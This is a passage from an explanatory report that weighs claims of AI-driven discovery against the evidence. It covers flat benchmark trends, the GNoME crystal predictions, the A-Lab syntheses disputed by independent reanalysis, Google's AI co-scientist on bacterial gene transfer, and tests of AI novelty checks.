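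The seven flat lines are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the measures were unlikely to show a recent change. One of the scheduling measures is updated once a year and had no figure for 2026. Nobody had improved the compression record since October 2023. The training record for the small language model has fallen regularly since September 2025, after eight months of little progress. METR also can't rule out that people were using AI without saying so.

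An announced record may also fall outside what the long-running measure covers. AI systems have found better ways to multiply matrices of particular sizes, but METR's measure tracks how the work grows as matrices become indefinitely large, and people have made every improvement on that measure. A large improvement to one part of a system can also have little effect on the whole. Google's AlphaEvolve made one important step in training Gemini 23% faster, but this reduced total training time by only 1%.

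The choice of problems probably matters too. Someone looking for a record can pick a problem that few people have worked on, while thousands of people have spent years improving programs like Stockfish. If gains in such heavily studied fields are getting harder to find, AI's contributions might be offsetting a slowdown, which would keep the trend line straight.

METR suggests that companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, which is plausible for methods of training AI models. Anthropic has limited how much its public model Fable 5 will help with such work. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for chess, where AI companies have little reason to hide an improvement.

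## Claimed discoveries in materials science and biology

A program can check a formal proof, but finding out whether a new compound will form in a furnace, or how a piece of DNA gets from one species of bacterium to another, requires an experiment. Other people then have to agree about what the experiment showed.

A claimed discovery in materials science or biology can be false, as when a laboratory misidentifies what it has made. Independent experts can catch this by repeating the experiment or reanalysing the data. A claim can also be true but already known, which a literature search should reveal. Or it can be true and new but trivial, like a familiar crystal with one element swapped for a chemically similar one. Recognising a trivial result requires a specialist's judgement, or a comparison with what people or simpler methods produce from the same starting point.

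### Google's 2.2 million crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. Neural networks picked out promising candidates, and a standard quantum-mechanical calculation estimated the energy of each. The networks then trained on the results. A structure counts as stable if no combination of other compounds containing the same atoms has a lower energy. About 381,000 of the new structures met this definition. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Google's paper on GNoME, puts the number of stable structures known before at 48,000.

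A program checked these structures, but only their calculated energy as perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero. This is some evidence that a compound could exist, but much weaker evidence that anyone could make it.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined whether GNoME's proposed structures were credible, novel and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. One proposed compound had 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms. About 11% of the 384,870 entries in GNoME's list of stable structures contained radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram.

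The most common problem was artificial sorting. Dysprosium and holmium atoms, for example, are so alike that they would almost certainly mix at random in a real crystal, but the calculation ignores the effect of heat and gives each element its own positions. The result is a new, less symmetrical crystal on paper, but a chemist who tried to make it would probably get a known, mixed one. Song, Law and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, tested this idea on 23 GNoME entries. The ordering of the atoms made almost no difference to the energy in 18 of them, but in none of the ten real crystals used for comparison. The 23 entries were chosen because they looked suspicious, so this doesn't show how common the problem is.

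Cheetham and Seshadri had also looked for problems in the first 250 entries of a smaller list, but they then picked ten entries at random from the list of stable structures. All ten had the structure of a known compound, usually with similar elements substituted or artificially sorted. Ten is a small sample. Even if a quarter of the listed structures were unlike any known one, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The list could therefore contain nearly 100,000 such structures, although most of it is probably less original than the announcement suggested.

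*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 5,000 entries that Google selected for public release. Only 3.6% used the same set of elements as any compound in the main database of known crystals since 1980, but 76.8% combined their elements in familiar proportions. A new combination of elements in familiar proportions can still be valuable. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves say most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds chemists already knew, so a longer list of credible compounds could help even if few entries are surprising.

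### What the robots made

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a laboratory at Berkeley. Its software proposed recipes based on published ones for similar materials. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how the products scattered X-rays, which produces a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. The software compared this pattern with the one it expected and, if the target was missing, tried another recipe. The team originally reported making 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

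Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They examined 36 compounds that the Berkeley team had classed as full successes and found problems with 35. For 24, there was already a known disordered version, in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, and there was no evidence that the A-Lab had made the ordered version instead. For 18, the expected X-ray pattern fitted the measurements very badly. Three were already in the database of known crystals.

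One target was an oxide of magnesium and nickel. If the two metals had been arranged as predicted, the X-ray pattern would have had an extra peak at about 21 degrees. It had no such peak, so the product was probably a mixed oxide that chemists had studied for years. Another target contained tin, antimony and lead, and its predicted X-ray pattern is almost identical to that of a known compound. A good match is nearly as likely if the laboratory made the known compound as if it made the predicted one, so the match has a likelihood ratio close to 1. That target and four others were versions of compounds that chemists had reported in the 1980s, and are related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

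The Berkeley team replied in a formal correction to its paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explain that by "new" they meant new to the A-Lab's software, and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They then reanalysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and classing four as inconclusive. The amended paper reports 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined.)

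The two sides disagree less than these numbers suggest. The Berkeley team counts a partly mixed version of the target as a success, so the A-Lab can succeed by making a compound that chemists already knew. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that the record supports the claim that the A-Lab can synthesize compounds automatically. That seems right, since the A-Lab often made compounds for which it had no recipe, although only 30% of the 353 recipes it tried worked.

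The results are much weaker evidence for another of the team's claims, that calculations can identify which compounds chemists will be able to make. Every target was stable or nearly stable according to the calculations, and the team didn't try any less stable compounds for comparison. Among the targets, calculated stability had no clear relationship to success. A high success rate is also less surprising if many of the targets were already known compounds.

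### What chemists have made since

According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), other scientists had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures by the time Google published them. This confirms those 736 but doesn't give a success rate for all 381,000, because nobody has tried to make most of the others or counted the failed attempts.

A few laboratories have since chosen GNoME candidates to synthesise. Naganuma and Kitagawa (2026), in *Experimental investigation of magnetic properties of MnFeCo4Si2 discovered by GNoME*, melted the elements together and got a nearly pure sample that stays magnetic up to 1,039 kelvin. Its X-ray pattern fitted the predicted structure, but they don't report comparing it with the pattern of a version whose metal atoms are mixed among their positions. Manganese, iron and cobalt are neighbours in the periodic table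 and scatter X-rays similarly, so the match is good evidence that the compound exists but weaker evidence that its atoms are arranged as GNoME predicted.

Other systems have had the same difficulty. Microsoft's MatterGen predicted an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but when chemists made it, the two metals were mixed (Juelsholt 2025, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*). In *Material Discovery Bench*, a 2026 test by the materials company Discovered Materials, seven language models searched for insulators that conduct heat well, for use in computer chips. The best model averaged four successful candidates per run according to calculations, but only one candidate from all seven models had a plausible recipe.

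Useful materials are even rarer. Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, said he had seen no major breakthrough from five or six years of intense AI work on materials (詹, 2026, *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*). New materials typically take 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory into products, so it is too early to conclude that none of these candidates will be useful.

### An unpublished answer about bacteria

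In February 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested it on a question they had already answered in unpublished work.

The question concerned stretches of DNA that travel between bacteria in virus-like particles. These elements make their own protein shells but need tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A tail usually fits only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the same elements turn up in many species. Penadés's team had found that the shells can pick up tails from different phages, which lets the elements enter different species. After two days, the co-scientist produced this explanation as its top hypothesis. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

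However, much of the answer was already in print. In 2023, the team had published a paper whose title says that these elements steal phage tails to spread, and the co-scientist had that paper. At the time, the researchers thought the elements took tails only from phages in the same cell, but they later found that the shells could also use tails outside the cell. The remaining step was to suggest that the tails came from a wider range of phages.

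Penadés acknowledged to New Scientist that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, which the system put together. He also told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved his team years of work. That is a reasonable defence, because the team had written the 2023 paper and still hadn't seen the answer immediately. But much of that time went into experiments, and the co-scientist did none. Its success is evidence that it can combine published clues into a good hypothesis, but not that it can establish whether the hypothesis is true.

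It is also hard to know how surprising the match was. The co-scientist offered five hypotheses, and Penadés thought all of them made sense. If a biologist with the same papers would have listed ten plausible explanations, the system would have had a one-in-ten chance of putting the right one first by luck. A better test would give the same papers and question to biologists from outside the field, and would cover many other unpublished results.

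### Can AI systems tell what is new?

AI systems that generate research ideas often include a step that rejects unoriginal ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven of these novelty checks and one of their own, ClaimNov. They disguised 95 published papers as 380 new proposals and, for each proposal, gave the check up to 20 papers, including the original. They also used 400 AI-generated ideas that did not appear in the earlier papers supplied but that researchers later published, at least in part. A good check should reject the disguised papers and keep the 400 ideas.

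| Novelty check | Disguised copies rejected (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 1.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0% |

Most of the existing checks either rejected many good ideas or rejected almost nothing. CoI-Agent did much better, and statistically it was about level with ClaimNov. (Liu and colleagues had to choose the pass marks for ResearchAgent and ScholarEval, which may have made them look worse than they are.)

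Even the best results come from a fairly easy version of the task, because the checks didn't have to find the original paper in the whole literature. All the proposals were about AI research, and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote them and judged them in nearly every check. Checking for novelty is somewhat easier in materials science, since crystals are easier to compare than ideas. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that, within seconds, found close matches in the database of known crystals for all 43 of the A-Lab's reported compounds. A chemist can use a close match to identify which known compound to rule out, though the match doesn't prove that the reported compound is old.

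### Hit rates and comparison groups

In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT trained a neural network to predict which compounds would stop *E. coli* bacteria from growing. About 5% of the 2,335 compounds in its training data did so. The team then tested the 99 compounds that the network rated highest in a separate drug library, and 51 stopped growth, compared with two of the 63 it rated lowest. This is strong evidence that the network could pick out antibacterial compounds. It doesn't show that all 51 were new kinds of antibiotic, since a close relative of a known one would also count as a hit.

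In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), Prein, O'Leary and colleagues trained a model to predict which compounds chemists can make and used it to search 4.4 million structures, including GNoME's. They tried to make 24 of them. Eight samples stuck to their containers and couldn't be tested. Seven of the other 16 matched their targets, a hit rate of 44%, though this rate doesn't measure how many of the compounds were new.

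In an earlier trial, a simpler version of the model chose nine targets using only their chemical formulas, and none worked. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in the new model's favour would arise by chance about 2% of the time, or 8% if the eight stuck samples count as failures. The new model is probably better, although the team didn't run the trials side by side.

The team had used a web-searching language model, and then an expert, to remove candidates that seemed to be known already. Even so, of the nine samples that contained the target or another compound with the same formula, three were nearly identical to known compounds in the training data, and three more had similar structures in the database of known crystals. Another paper had already reported making a seventh, which came from GNoME's list. Prein and colleagues describe just one of their successes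 as completely novel. The seven hits in 24 attempts are relevant to the claim that the model can choose compounds that a laboratory can make, but the number that supports the claim that it can discover new ones is closer to one.

Researchers can also make such results more convincing by deciding in advance what counts as success. *Computational references are not experiments* (2026) describes a test of predicted battery voltages in which the team set its pass marks before calculating results. This prevents people from adjusting the standard to fit the outcome, but it doesn't supply a comparison group or an independent judge. For new materials, an outside laboratory could provide both by trying to make one batch of compounds chosen by the model and another chosen by chemists, without knowing which was which.
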